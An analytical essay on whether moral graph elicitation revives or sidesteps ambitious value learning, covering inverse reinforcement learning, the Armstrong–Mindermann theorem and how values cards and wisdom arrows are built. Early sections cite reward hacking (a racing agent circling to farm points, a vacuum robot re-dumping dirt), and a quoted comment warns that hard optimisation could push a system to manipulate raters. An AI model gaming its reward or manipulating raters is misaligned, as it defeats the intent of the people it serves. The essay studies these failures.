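# Does Moral Graph Elicitation Revive Ambitious Value Learning or Sidestep It?

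## The two ideas and the question between them

Ambitious value learning is the plan to have an AI system learn human values well enough that a system far more capable than humans could safely optimise for them. It belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people actually want. A researcher who doubted the plan would work gave its clearest statement in 2018. The Meaning Alignment Institute, a research organisation, proposed moral graph elicitation in 2024 as a way to decide what to align AI systems to. In this procedure, people describe their values in interviews and judge which values are wiser in which contexts. Whether moral graphs revive the older plan or sidestep it depends a good deal on what that plan was.

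### Reward functions, written and inferred

A reward function is a rule that scores outcomes or actions by how much an agent values them. In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies this function, and the system searches for the policy (the full description of what it does in every situation) that collects the highest total score. The system optimises the rule as written, which is often not what the programmer meant. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites a real example, in which a program playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners never finished the course because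 it had found a bug that let it score highly by crashing round in circles.

A vacuum cleaner that fails in this way does little harm, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect such failures to become more frequent and more serious as systems outperform people, act too fast for constant oversight and take on jobs like planning cities. Norbert Wiener warned in 1960, in a passage that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues quote, that if we cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, we need to know beforehand that we have given it a purpose "which we really desire". This reasoning suggests that a very capable AI would need a correct statement of human values, but writing one by hand looked hopeless. Anca Dragan, one of Hadfield-Menell's co-authors, recalls in the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* that researchers used to pretend that a perfect reward function "falls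 from the sky", and that such worries pushed them towards learning the function from people.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the classic technique for doing so. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) reverses the usual problem by starting with an agent's behaviour and finding the reward function that the agent is optimising. *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) addresses tasks such as driving, where people can show what they want more easily than they can write down how to trade one consideration against another. A system with the right reward function could drive better than its teacher or cope with a new environment, whereas one that only copies the teacher can at best match them.

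The inference needs an assumption that links values to behaviour. Ng and Russell assumed that the agent acts optimally. A common weaker assumption is that the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(value of the action), so better actions are likelier but mistakes still happen. Even if the agent acts optimally, many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and a function that scores everything zero fits any behaviour. To choose among the candidates, Ng and Russell used a heuristic that prefers the function that most sharply separates the observed policy from worse ones.

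A toy problem from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows how this can go wrong. A person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. The person values p paperclips and q staples at θp + (1 − θ)q, where θ is between 0 and 1. Suppose θ is 0.52. If the person considers only their own two items, they make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. A robot that assumes this choice is optimal learns only that θ is above one half. If it started with every value of θ equally likely, its average estimate is now 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips. Those are worth 46.8 to the person, while 50 of each would have been worth 50. The person would have done better to make one of each, accepting a loss of 0.04 to teach the robot that θ is close to one half.

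Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recast value learning as a cooperative game in which the person knows the reward function, the robot does not, and both are scored by that function alone. In this game, it makes sense for the person to explain and for the robot to ask questions. So by 2016, researchers were already considering the idea that a machine might learn values by talking to people as well as by watching them.

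### Ambitious value learning: scope and source

The standard definition of ambitious value learning comes from a sequence of posts that Rohin Shah assembled in 2018 on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research. In *What is ambitious value learning?*, Shah (2018) presents the plan as a possible answer to the specification problem, which is how to define the behaviour we would want from an AI system. The problem leaves aside how to compute that behaviour, so even hopelessly impractical schemes are allowed. Under the plan, the AI learns an explicit utility function from human behaviour and maximises its expected value. For Shah's purposes, a reward function would work as well, as long as it can depend on the whole history of events.

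Shah assumes the plan has as much computing power and data as anyone could want. The data might include what a person would do in an arbitrarily complicated simulation, with false memories of their life so far. This assumption sets aside several practical dangers, such as an AI acting on its estimate of human values before the estimate has settled. It also means that any objection that still applies is serious.

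Shah also assumes that values can be expressed as a function to maximise, and he acknowledges that he simply stipulates this. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) traces a long line of critics who dispute the assumption.

In *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, the post that closes this part of the sequence, Shah describes the aim as inferring, "by looking at human behavior", a utility function that is "safe to maximize". This aim involves two separate commitments. One is about the source, which is data about humans. The other is about scope, since the utility function must stay safe when something much more capable than us optimises hard for it.

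An approach can have either the source or the scope without the other. Much work on inverse reinforcement learning has only the source, since a system that learns to drive from human drivers needs a reward function that only has to work on roads. A philosopher who worked out the correct theory of value by reflection alone would have the scope but not the source. Shah's plan is ambitious because it aims to learn a target with the full scope from the data. Shah allows that a function might miss the true human values, if those exist, and still be good enough to optimise.

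### Why unlimited data does not finish the job

More data alone may not resolve the remaining trouble. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, an essay Shah included in the sequence, Paul Christiano supposes that we have unlimited computation and the complete human policy, a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. His "easy" problem is to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants, and he judged it wide open.

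The argument is that the table lets an AI predict a person perfectly, and therefore imitate them perfectly, but an imitator makes every mistake the person makes. To do better, the AI must sometimes depart from the table. It then needs a model of human error to tell which choices express what the person wants and which come from bias, haste or ignorance. Christiano calls this model "the main affair" because it determines which parts of human behaviour the AI keeps.

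Suppose a person resolves every month to save but spends the money every payday. The person may value spending and merely like to talk about saving. Or they may want the savings but suffer from hyperbolic discounting, a bias that Shah uses as a stock example in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2020). People with this bias discount the future more steeply than they could rationally defend. Both explanations can predict the same resolutions and the same spending on every payday, past and future. An AI managing the person's money would have to do opposite things depending on which explanation is right.

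Ordinary machine learning can't choose between the models, because it selects for predictive accuracy and they are equally accurate. The error models researchers used were crude, mostly random noise around good choices, whereas human decisions come from a tangle of processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. Christiano remarks that a principled answer to what the brain is optimising would most likely be something like reproductive success, which nobody wants an AI to maximise on our behalf. Simple error models do work in narrow domains. Christiano thinks they will probably be good enough for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

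None of this proves that a good error model cannot exist, and an imperfect one might be good enough. Later results are mixed on how accurate it must be. In another talk, *Optimized Misalignment*, Dragan reports that a tiny error in the model of the human, in the wrong place, can ruin the reward function that a system learns. She also reports that a better model of the human guarantees a better reward function if, roughly, the evidence from human behaviour peaks at a single best guess about the reward and nowhere else. Dragan thinks real people probably violate this condition, though not by much.

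In a 2018 NeurIPS paper, Armstrong and Mindermann turned this kind of doubt into a theorem. They proved that even complete knowledge of a person's policy does not single out a reward function without normative assumptions that no observation could supply. Shah thought researchers could either add assumptions or sidestep the formalism in which the difficulty arises.

### Moral graph elicitation

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) start by having a chatbot interview participants about a hard question. The chatbot draws out their attentional policies, the things they pay attention to when making a choice. The policies that matter to a participant for their own sake go onto a values card, a short written record of one value. A language model then writes transition stories, in which someone moves from one value to another, and other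 participants judge whether that person became wiser. If a majority says yes, an arrow joins the two cards for that context, and the cards and arrows together form the moral graph. The team tried this with 500 Americans and three divisive questions, one of them from a Christian girl considering an abortion. In a talk of the same title, Klingefjord describes the graph as a kind of alternative to a constitution, the written list of principles that some developers use to train their models.

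Klingefjord and colleagues do not cite Armstrong and Mindermann, so readers have to compare the method with the theorem themselves. They come closest to the theorem's subject when they discuss two "black box" approaches. One is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and the other is coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI act on what people would want if they knew more and had grown wiser together. On their account, both have a machine watch people and guess what lies behind their behaviour, whereas a moral graph is an explicit snapshot of what people care about, which anyone can inspect.

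This description fits classic inverse reinforcement learning. It fits the work of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues less well, because in their example a human explains how to make coffee and the robot may ask what the button with the puffy steam symbol does. Shah also counts what people say, as well as what they do, as human behaviour. Asking people instead of watching them is a real change of method, but a method that asks people can still be ambitious value learning.

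The scope of the method is also unsettled. Klingefjord and colleagues want an alignment target, meaning a data structure that developers can turn into an objective function and then approximately optimise. They hope it can scale to superintelligence, with a far more capable AI adding new values and arrows and people checking them. In the funding proposal *Wise AI*, Klingefjord writes about models capable of superhuman moral reasoning. But the trial covered only what a chatbot should consider when answering three questions, and the team left training a model for later.

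They argue that a moral graph is less prone to over-optimisation than a single goal because each value applies only within its context, but concede that over-optimisation could still occur inside a context. A commenter on *new paper on aligning ai with human values*, the post that announced the work on the forum LessWrong, objected that if a system optimised hard for text that people rate highly on particular values, the usual problems would return, including an incentive to manipulate the raters. On this view, any safety comes from using a language model that pursues the values only mildly, and little of it comes from how the cards express them. That seems right on the published evidence, because nobody had yet tested a moral graph under heavy optimisation.

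### Three readings

On one reading, moral graph elicitation avoids the 2018 problem. People report their values, so nobody has to infer them from behaviour, and a theorem about that inference does not apply.

One could also argue that the theorem applies and that the method meets its requirement. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that someone must add normative assumptions, and a participant who judges that a person became wiser by moving from one value to another is making a normative claim. Enough of these claims from ordinary people might supply the missing assumptions.

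A more sceptical reader could argue that moral graph elicitation has moved the assumptions to its designers and a language model. Klingefjord and colleagues decided what counts as a value and what "wiser" means, and the model conducted the interviews and wrote the stories.

"Revives" and "sidesteps" cut across these readings, because each word can be about scope or about source:

| | Revives | Sidesteps |
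|---|---|---|
| Scope | A moral graph could be a safe target for a system far more capable than humans. | A moral graph guides AI systems within particular contexts, and nobody needs a target that withstands unlimited optimisation. |
| Source | Interviews and wisdom judgments are better data about humans, from which someone still has to work out what they value. | People state their values directly, so the step from behaviour to values drops out. |

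One can consistently choose from different columns. Klingefjord and colleagues seem to hope for a revival of the scope with a new source, while the LessWrong commenter could accept everything they say about the source and still reject the scope. The three readings are mainly about the source, so deciding between them would leave the question of scope open. A moral graph might fail under heavy optimisation even if it had no hidden assumptions, and a chatbot that advises parents might work well with a graph full of them.

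## The 2018 proof that behaviour does not fix a person's values

Armstrong and Mindermann make the same generous assumption as Christiano, that an AI knows a person's complete policy. They prove that the person's values could still be anything.

### Any reward function fits any policy

The person's policy is π. Speaking counts as an action. A situation can include everything that has happened so far, so π also covers people who learn or change their minds. A reward function R assigns scores from −1 to 1. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's rationality, irrationality and bias. If p(R) = π, the pair (p, R) is a decomposition of the policy.

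The theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. One such planner returns π whatever reward function it is given. Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial. The planner describes someone who would behave the same way whether they wanted to live or to die. Our belief that no such person exists is an assumption about planners, and nothing in the policy supports it.

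Suppose someone picks cake over salad at every lunch. Cake might be worth 0.3 to them now but do 0.5 of harm to their later health, while salad is worth 0.1 now and does no harm. Salad is then better overall, and they pick cake because they count only the present. Alternatively, the later harm might be only 0.1, in which case cake is better overall and they are choosing well. As with the would-be saver, both explanations predict the same behaviour, but an AI ordering lunch should bring salad in the first case and cake in the second.

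Looking at the person's other behaviour doesn't settle what they value, because a reward function with enough distinctions can make any apparent mistake count as what the person wanted. Shah used a cake example in the AXRP interview, and the host, Filan, objected that people who eat cake also put on seat belts, which is good evidence that they care about staying alive. Shah replied that an AI that assumes perfect rationality could conclude that they mind dying in an accident but don't mind dying from the effects of eating cake.

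The same gap appears in Bayesian inference. The probability of a policy given a reward function is a sum over planners, P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p), and computing it requires P(p), the prior probability of each planner. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of Hume's is-ought problem, since we cannot infer what ought to happen for a person from what they do without an extra premise.

Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Adding a constant to a reward function, or multiplying it by a positive number, is harmless because it does not change which behaviour is best. Other ambiguities disappear if one can watch an optimal agent in a wide enough range of environments. Ambiguity about rationality can remain, because a planner can also fit whatever the person does in the new environments.

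### How badly an AI could do

An AI that doesn't know the reward function cannot find a cautious policy that does tolerably well under all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann show this with a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. A policy's regret under a reward function is the highest total reward obtainable minus the total the policy obtains. For every policy, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible for any policy under any reward function.

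The half comes from comparing a reward function R with its negative, −R, where R is the reward function with the widest gap, G, between the best and worst policies. The AI's regret under R is the best policy's total reward minus the AI's own. Under −R, the ranking of policies is reversed, so the AI's regret is its total under R minus the worst policy's total under R. These two regrets add up to G, so at least one is G/2 or more. G is also the largest possible regret, because R has the widest gap.

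Suppose that at lunch either cake is worth 1 and salad −1, or the reverse. An AI that always orders cake has a regret of 0 per meal in the first case and 2 in the second. One that alternates has an average regret of 1 per meal in both cases, which is the lowest that any mix of orders can guarantee.

In their introduction, Armstrong and Mindermann call the potential regret "near-maximal", but this inequality guarantees only half the maximum. An AI that relies entirely on one guess may reach the maximum, as the cake-only AI does. The theorem also describes only the worst case and doesn't give the probability that it will happen.

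### Why simplicity does not help

So far this is a No Free Lunch theorem, a proof that no method of inference succeeds without some assumption about the problems it will face. Such theorems rarely cause difficulty in practice. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any set of data points, but we manage by preferring simple ones. The 2018 paper's new argument is that preferring simplicity doesn't solve the problem for value learning.

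Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. They then construct three degenerate decompositions, which fit the policy perfectly and tell us nothing useful about the person:

- The indifferent planner, which returns π whatever goes in, paired with a reward function that is zero everywhere.
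- The greedy planner, which takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, paired with a reward of 1 for whatever the person in fact does and 0 for everything else.
- The negatives of both parts of the greedy pair: a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and a reward of −1 for whatever the person does.

Here they are for the cake-eater, along with the two explanations from before and the exact reversal of the short-sighted one:

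| Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | What an AI maximising the reward would order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 0.3 now, −0.5 later | 0.1 now | Salad |
| Fully rational | 0.3 now, −0.1 later | 0.1 now | Cake |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Anything |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | Cake |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | Salad |
| Flips the sign of every score, then plans short-sightedly | −0.3 now, 0.5 later | −0.1 now | Cake |

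All six planners choose cake at every lunch. If the short-sighted explanation is right, an AI that adopted the last row would order whatever is worse for the person.

A preference for simplicity can't rule these out. For any decomposition (p, R), including the sensible one, running p on R gives π, so a short addition turns a program that outputs the pair into one that outputs π. Another short addition turns that into a program that outputs any one of the degenerate pairs. The indifferent planner, for instance, needs only an instruction to ignore its input and return π. If the two additions total c bits, each degenerate pair is at most c bits longer than the simplest decomposition. A sensible account of a person might take billions of bits, but it could be at most c bits shorter than the degenerate ones.

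Reversing the reward function is even easier. If it has a minus sign in front of it and the planner flips the sign back before planning, the behaviour is identical. The description grows by a few symbols at most, so a simplicity prior gives almost the same weight to what a person wants and to its exact opposite.

Both results depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible decomposition and every other decomposition takes an enormous program. The formal results therefore assume a "reasonable" language, defined as one in which the basic operations above take only short programs. Nobody has settled which languages are reasonable in general, but this condition is mild, because a language that fails it has the answer built in.

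Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem either. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider counting running time as well as length, since the greedy planner seems wasteful if it must run the whole policy once for every possible action. But if planners can read the code of reward functions, a slightly more sophisticated program avoids the waste. Limiting only the complexity of the reward function favours the reward that is zero everywhere, and limiting only the complexity of the planner favours the greedy planner. Even if the planner and reward had to be about equally complex, a decomposition could use the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in others.

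### What they proved and what they argued

The paper's main result on simplicity, labelled an informal theorem, is that degenerate decompositions are simpler than the sensible one. The proofs show only that the degenerate pairs are within c bits of the simplest decomposition, and they leave open whether the sensible pair is too. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is not (Conjecture 9) and support this with what they call mostly qualitative arguments. A formal argument would be hard to give, because it would need a formal definition of "sensible", which would itself largely solve the problem.

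They argue first that any sensible decomposition contains a vast amount of detail about bias. In one experiment, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers. A full account of a person has to specify how strong this effect is, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. But the policy already contains these choices, so the detail supports their argument only if a decomposition needs information that is not in the policy.

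Armstrong and Mindermann cite disagreement about what is rational as evidence that no short rule derives the sensible decomposition from the policy alone. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People differ over the rational choice in the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. People's assessments of themselves also shift. This much disagreement would be surprising if such a rule existed. Philosophers and economists have also looked for one for a very long time without success, which the paper offers as an indication rather than a proof.

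I think the conjecture is plausible but not secure. Disagreement shows that picking one decomposition from those people find sensible takes extra information, but not that every sensible decomposition is complex. If there are many, the simplest might need little information beyond the policy. A long failure to find a short rule is also weak evidence that none exists.

A preference for simple explanations does not identify the right decomposition, whether or not the conjecture is true. If it is true, an AI with that preference will favour a degenerate decomposition. If it is false, the sensible decomposition may be about as simple as the degenerate ones, but the preference still does not rule out those or the exact reversal of the sensible one.

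### Alice's poker hand

The theorem is about policies, and two people can take the same action for different reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. Her two kings and the cards on the table give her a full house, which Bob can beat only if he holds a pair of tens. He is unlikely to have them, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls his bet.

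She may want the money, in which case she judged Bob's hand from the cards and expected to win. Or she may be attracted to Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win a large pot, in which case she judged his hand from his confidence and expected to lose. The two reward functions are exact negatives of each other in this hand, and calling is rational under both.

Suppose we could read the procedure in Alice's head. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the other, she estimates her chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Her action is the same in both, but she seems to be playing for money in the first and for love in the second.

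So facts about a person's inner workings could narrow the choice where behaviour cannot. But the two procedures look different to us because their variables have names like "Bob's behaviour" and "chance of winning". Neurons have no such labels, so someone has to decide which pattern in a brain stands for an estimate of winning. Philosophers call this the symbol grounding problem.

In practice, we could learn a lot about Alice by watching her play other hands, especially one in which she knew Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, but reply that we can do so only because we already make many normative assumptions when we interpret other people. They also use these assumptions to explain why people routinely infer what others want and often agree about it. The theorem applies to human observers too, so people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn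 from observation.

### Whether there is a true decomposition to find

A different objection is that it was a mistake to look for a person's true reward function. Goals and biases are a rough way to describe people, useful because they let us predict a lot of behaviour from little information. Perhaps there is no fact about which reward function a person really has, in which case the theorem does not show that there is something we cannot learn.

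Incomplete preferences lend this objection some support. Someone might be unable to rank a career in music against one in medicine, without thinking them equally good. If forced to choose, they will decide by some secondary criterion, perhaps partly at random. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) shows that the choices of a fully rational person in this position resemble those of someone who has a complete ranking and makes noisy mistakes. An AI that assumes every person has a complete reward function would then treat some of the rational person's choices as mistakes.

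If the objection is right, the regret bound no longer has its most straightforward meaning, because there is no true reward against which to measure the AI's regret. But the AI still has to act, so it needs a standard for which accounts of a person are acceptable, and that standard would itself be a normative assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann are closer to this position than their phrase "true decomposition" suggests, since by a reasonable decomposition they mean one that is "compatible with human judgements about rationality".

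### How much someone has to assume

Armstrong and Mindermann hoped that value learning would not need strong normative assumptions, and their 2018 paper does not prove that it does, although that is a common summary of it. Their abstract calls for "simple" assumptions, and they end by hoping that "minimal assumptions about planner and reward" would let an AI infer the rest from enough data. Armstrong went on to propose several candidates. But a simple assumption can still be strong. For example, the assumption that a person is perfectly rational is easy to state, but it excludes almost every planner.

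Instead of assuming people's biases, one could try to learn them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with simulated people moving around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some of the simulated people planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to hyperbolic discounting, and each type also had a noisy version. The researchers trained a neural network to act as the planner and fitted reward functions alongside it. They scored each inferred reward function by planning perfectly with it and measuring how much of the available true reward the plan collected.

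Their basic assumption was that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. With that assumption alone, the inferred reward functions collected on average 2.6% of the available reward with one training method and −3.9% with another, about what one would expect from a random guess. When they added the assumption that people are close to optimal, by first training the network to imitate perfect planners, the averages rose to about 86% and 85%. Giving the network the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 tasks gave 89.5%, which Shah told Filan was a smaller advantage than he had expected.

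The appendix tables show that the system correctly predicted 72.4% of a perfect planner's moves on new grids without the near-optimal starting point, and 63.6% with it. Yet the version that predicted behaviour better had learned an almost worthless reward function. This result illustrates the theorem and supports Christiano's worry about selecting models for predictive accuracy.

These assumptions may not have been minimal. Shah and colleagues call the idea that people have the same bias across many tasks "very strong", and Shah admitted in the interview that he could not write down a formal version of it. In the code, it amounts to using a single neural network and relying on such networks' tendency to find simple solutions. The experiment also assumed, less conspicuously, that rewards depended only on the square a person was in and not on the move they made, which excludes the greedy pair's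 reward for "whatever the person does". The near-optimality assumption could not have excluded that pair, because someone who wants to do exactly what they do is perfectly rational.

Learning the planner also reduced how much reward was recovered. When the simulated person was a perfect planner, an exact planning algorithm recovered 98.1% of the reward, compared with about 87% for the learned planners. The researchers concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning biases. But wrongly assuming that the person was optimal could be much worse than using an inaccurate learned planner. The same exact algorithm, which made that assumption, recovered only 8.7% once the person's choices became noisy.

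A known bias can even help an observer infer what a person wants. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole wherever the larger reward is, so their choice reveals nothing about what they want. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward they prefer, but an observer can infer this preference only if they already know about the optimism. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the standard models of human behaviour are wrong in most applications, and that researchers had done little to find out how much this matters.

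More recent work specifies more exactly which assumptions allow which conclusions about a person's values, but it still needs assumptions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares the machine-learning literature with a branch of economics that has faced the same problem since the 1980s. Even if people are rational and only their passing tastes are hidden, a reward function that scores each action by the logarithm of how often the person takes it always fits their behaviour perfectly. This is a graded version of the greedy pair's reward. Watching someone in two sufficiently different environments can determine their reward function up to a constant, but only if they plan rationally in both.

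Rawat and Rust conclude that researchers must impose "strong a priori assumptions about rewards and beliefs", and add that there is little work on people with limited rationality. They also report successes. For example, economists have fitted models to the control group of a field experiment and then used them to predict accurately how the treatment group would behave. This is good evidence that the models capture behaviour, but it can't show what people value, because every decomposition of the same policy would have passed the same test.

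In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) infer reward functions from the behaviour of imperfect people. Someone declares an upper limit on how far each person's behaviour falls short of the best possible. The method keeps every reward function consistent with all the limits, so adding people can shrink the set but never enlarge it. If the people vary enough, the set can approach the one that a perfect planner's behaviour would have allowed, even if nobody in the data is close to perfect.

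This impressive result shows that near-optimality is not essential. But the limits come from outside the data, and they must be loose enough not to exclude the true reward function. A reward function that scores everything equally also fits the limits, since nobody can fall short under it, so Kim and colleagues need further rules to choose among the remaining reward functions. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) runs into a similar problem when one player responds to another. A single fixed pair of policies can leave the responding player's reward function undetermined, and the paper settles for one that approximately preserves the players' strategic behaviour.

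*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) makes the same point with a simple argument. It considers two possible worlds that produce exactly the same archive of a person's life, but in which the best action for that person differs. Any procedure that relies only on the archive behaves identically in both worlds. Its chances of choosing correctly in each therefore add up to at most 1, so in at least one world it is wrong at least half the time, however long the archive grows. The bound covers only passive records, and the person's answer to a new question might still distinguish the two worlds. Asking would add nothing in the 2018 set-up, because the AI already knows how the person would answer.

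## How a moral graph is built

Klingefjord and colleagues describe moral graph elicitation as a function that takes scenarios and participants and returns contexts, values and arrows between values. A scenario is a situation in which it is unclear how a language model should behave, such as the question from the Christian girl considering an abortion. A context is a short phrase, written by a language model, that names one morally important aspect of a scenario, such as "When advising someone in distress". Each arrow holds only within its context, so the arrow between two values can point in opposite directions in different contexts.

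### What counts as a value

Other projects had already asked the public what an AI system should value. In collective constitutional AI, for example, participants vote on one another's proposed principles for a chatbot. The principles that won support included "The AI should be fun" and one saying that it should always do the right thing. Klingefjord and colleagues object that such a list mixes policies, goals and vague hopes, and that two people who vote for the same sentence may have different values in mind.

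Klingefjord and colleagues base their own definition on the philosopher Charles Taylor, for whom values are "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". Suppose you are choosing a restaurant where you can reconnect with a dear friend. You check that it is open, and you look for somewhere that allows the intimacy you value in a friendship. Both are criteria, but only the second is a value, because you care about the opening hours in order to get in, whereas the intimacy is part of what you want to honour by meeting. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives acquiring wealth as another criterion that this test excludes. Klingefjord and colleagues admit in a footnote that the line between the two kinds of criterion is a little vague, and they do not try to defend it.

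They find these criteria by looking at what people attend to when choosing. On their model, a person makes a choice through a series of smaller decisions, keeping or dropping options, and what the person attends to along the way reveals the criteria they are using. An attentional policy is one such criterion. (It is much narrower than a policy in the 2018 theorem, which covers everything a person does.) Some attentional policies matter to people for their own sake, because they consider attending to these things part of living well. The final definition of a value is a set of such policies that people often use together in the same kind of choice.

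Under this definition, "honesty" is several values. One person trying to be honest notices whether the words feel right in their body as they speak. Another thinks about how the listener could misunderstand, and a third about how strong the evidence is. They would get three different values cards. In the talk about the work, Klingefjord tells the audience to ignore a card's title and description, which a language model generates, and look at the list of attentional policies.

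Political slogans do not count as values either, though a value may lie behind one. In the interviews, the concern behind "pro-choice" was to encourage the girl to make her own decision without pushing any agenda. The concern behind the rule that she should follow her religious leader was that she should have people around her with more wisdom and experience. The team expected agreement in large part because a chatbot could act on both concerns in the same reply.

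### The interview

Each participant in the trial picked one of three scenarios: the question about abortion, one from a parent whose ten-year-old son refuses to do his homework and spends all his time at the computer, and one asking what weapons the January 6 rioters used. The chatbot then asked what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. *OpenAI x DFT*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's earlier report on the same trial, says this wording matters because people will always disagree about what a model should say but agree much more about what it should take into account.

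Most people do not talk about their values as attentional policies. They offer goals, rules or slogans, so the interviewer, which was OpenAI's model GPT-4 with special instructions, had four ways of getting further:

- It usually began by asking what the participant pays attention to when choosing by the value they had mentioned.
- If the participant gave a slogan or a rule, it could ask what they look at when deciding that the rule is right, and what good thing the rule is there to protect.
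- If they had no answer, it could ask for a story from their own life in which they lived by this value or a similar one.
- If no story came to mind, it could ask about someone they admired for living by the value, and what that person would pay attention to.

Once the chatbot had some attentional policies, it checked that the participant valued them for their own sake. A separate prompt then turned them into a values card, and the participant could ask for changes. In the trial, 97% of participants reached the values card stage, including people who began with "Abortion is murder".

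Inspiring Discipline, a card from the parenting scenario, shows the format. Its one-line summary is that ChatGPT should inspire and instil discipline. Its attentional policies are examples of discipline that can inspire the user, role models who embody it, strategies for instilling it, and the sense of achievement from disciplined actions. The check seems to have been lenient here, since strategies for instilling discipline are a means to discipline, much as opening hours are a means to dinner.

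In the interview, the chatbot asks about choices the participant has made, but the card contains instructions for ChatGPT. The right values for a person and for a language model could differ. A good human therapist, for example, may attend to things that an AI system in the same conversation should leave alone. Klingefjord and colleagues list this as a limitation of the method and think a modified interview could address it.

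### Merging duplicate cards

Many participants will describe the same value in different words. If each kept a separate card, support for that value would be split across the cards. The software therefore keeps a pool of standard cards, which starts empty. After GPT-4 drafts a new card, the software looks for existing cards with similar attentional policies, then uses another prompt to check whether any of them describes the same value.

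Two cards count as the same value if they meet four conditions. Someone following one card's list must notice exactly the same things as someone following the other's. A person who produced one card must feel that the other fully captures what they care about. The cards must be about equally detailed. If any difference remains, the people behind the cards must be willing to call it an oversight and correct both cards. If a participant's new card matches an existing one, the participant sees the existing card and says how well it represents them. Otherwise, the new card joins the pool.

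These conditions are strict, but a language model decides whether they hold, and two of them are predictions about what people would say. The process also compresses the interviews. The trial ended with 85 cards, about one for every six participants.

### What makes one value wiser than another

A model given a set of cards still needs a way to decide which one to follow. Klingefjord and colleagues reject having people vote for their favourites, for two reasons. People live in different circumstances, so a value that suits one person's life may be useless in another's. People also learn, and a vote or an average would settle on what the researchers call "the fat middle of wisdom" and lose whatever a few people had worked out before the rest. The researchers instead ask how the values are related.

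In Edelman and colleagues' definition, a person considers one value wiser than another in a given context if, having learned to choose by the first, "they no longer need to choose by" the second. The wiser value can replace the older one by clarifying what was important about it all along, or by balancing it with other things that matter. For example, someone torn between honesty and tact might come to choose by respect for the person they are talking to. Edelman and colleagues suggest that this respect could explain when each should come first.

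This definition needs no ultimate standard of goodness, because it only compares two values in one context. It is also relative to a person, since it defines what it means for someone to consider one value wiser than another. It leaves open whether being wiser is anything more than being considered wiser.

The method's first design, in the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, asked participants directly whether someone else's value was more comprehensive than their own, so that a model could consider that value alone. This is hard to judge. By the time of the trial, the team had switched to transition stories, and participants were able to make the comparison that way.

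### The discipline and curiosity story

GPT-4 writes the stories in the background while the interviews go on. In one prompt, it groups cards that could plausibly be more and less wise versions of each other. Before writing a story for a pair of cards from the same group, it works out what both values were really about, what moving from the first to the second clarified about the first, and how the relevant attentional policies change.

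One pair came from the parenting scenario, in the context "When motivation is an issue". The first card was Inspiring Discipline, and the second was Igniting Curiosity, whose attentional policies included moments when the user's eyes light up with interest and opportunities to guide them towards their passions. GPT-4 proposed that both values were about achievement and personal growth, and that curiosity could drive these more powerfully than discipline alone. Role models still fit the second value, since people who are curious about a field often achieve great things in it.

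In the finished story, the narrator used to think discipline was the key to success. They stuck to routines and followed role models, but often felt exhausted and uninspired. Then they talked to a friend about astronomy, a shared interest, and the narrator read about it for hours without having to force anything. They concluded that curiosity is a more enjoyable and sustainable way to grow.

Participants agreed that this was a gain in wisdom. They saw no such gain between Igniting Curiosity and a third card, about fostering a healthy family environment, so the graph has no arrow between those two. Klingefjord and colleagues call a move between them a shift in focus, because someone who makes it has decided that a different good matters rather than found a better way to pursue the same one.

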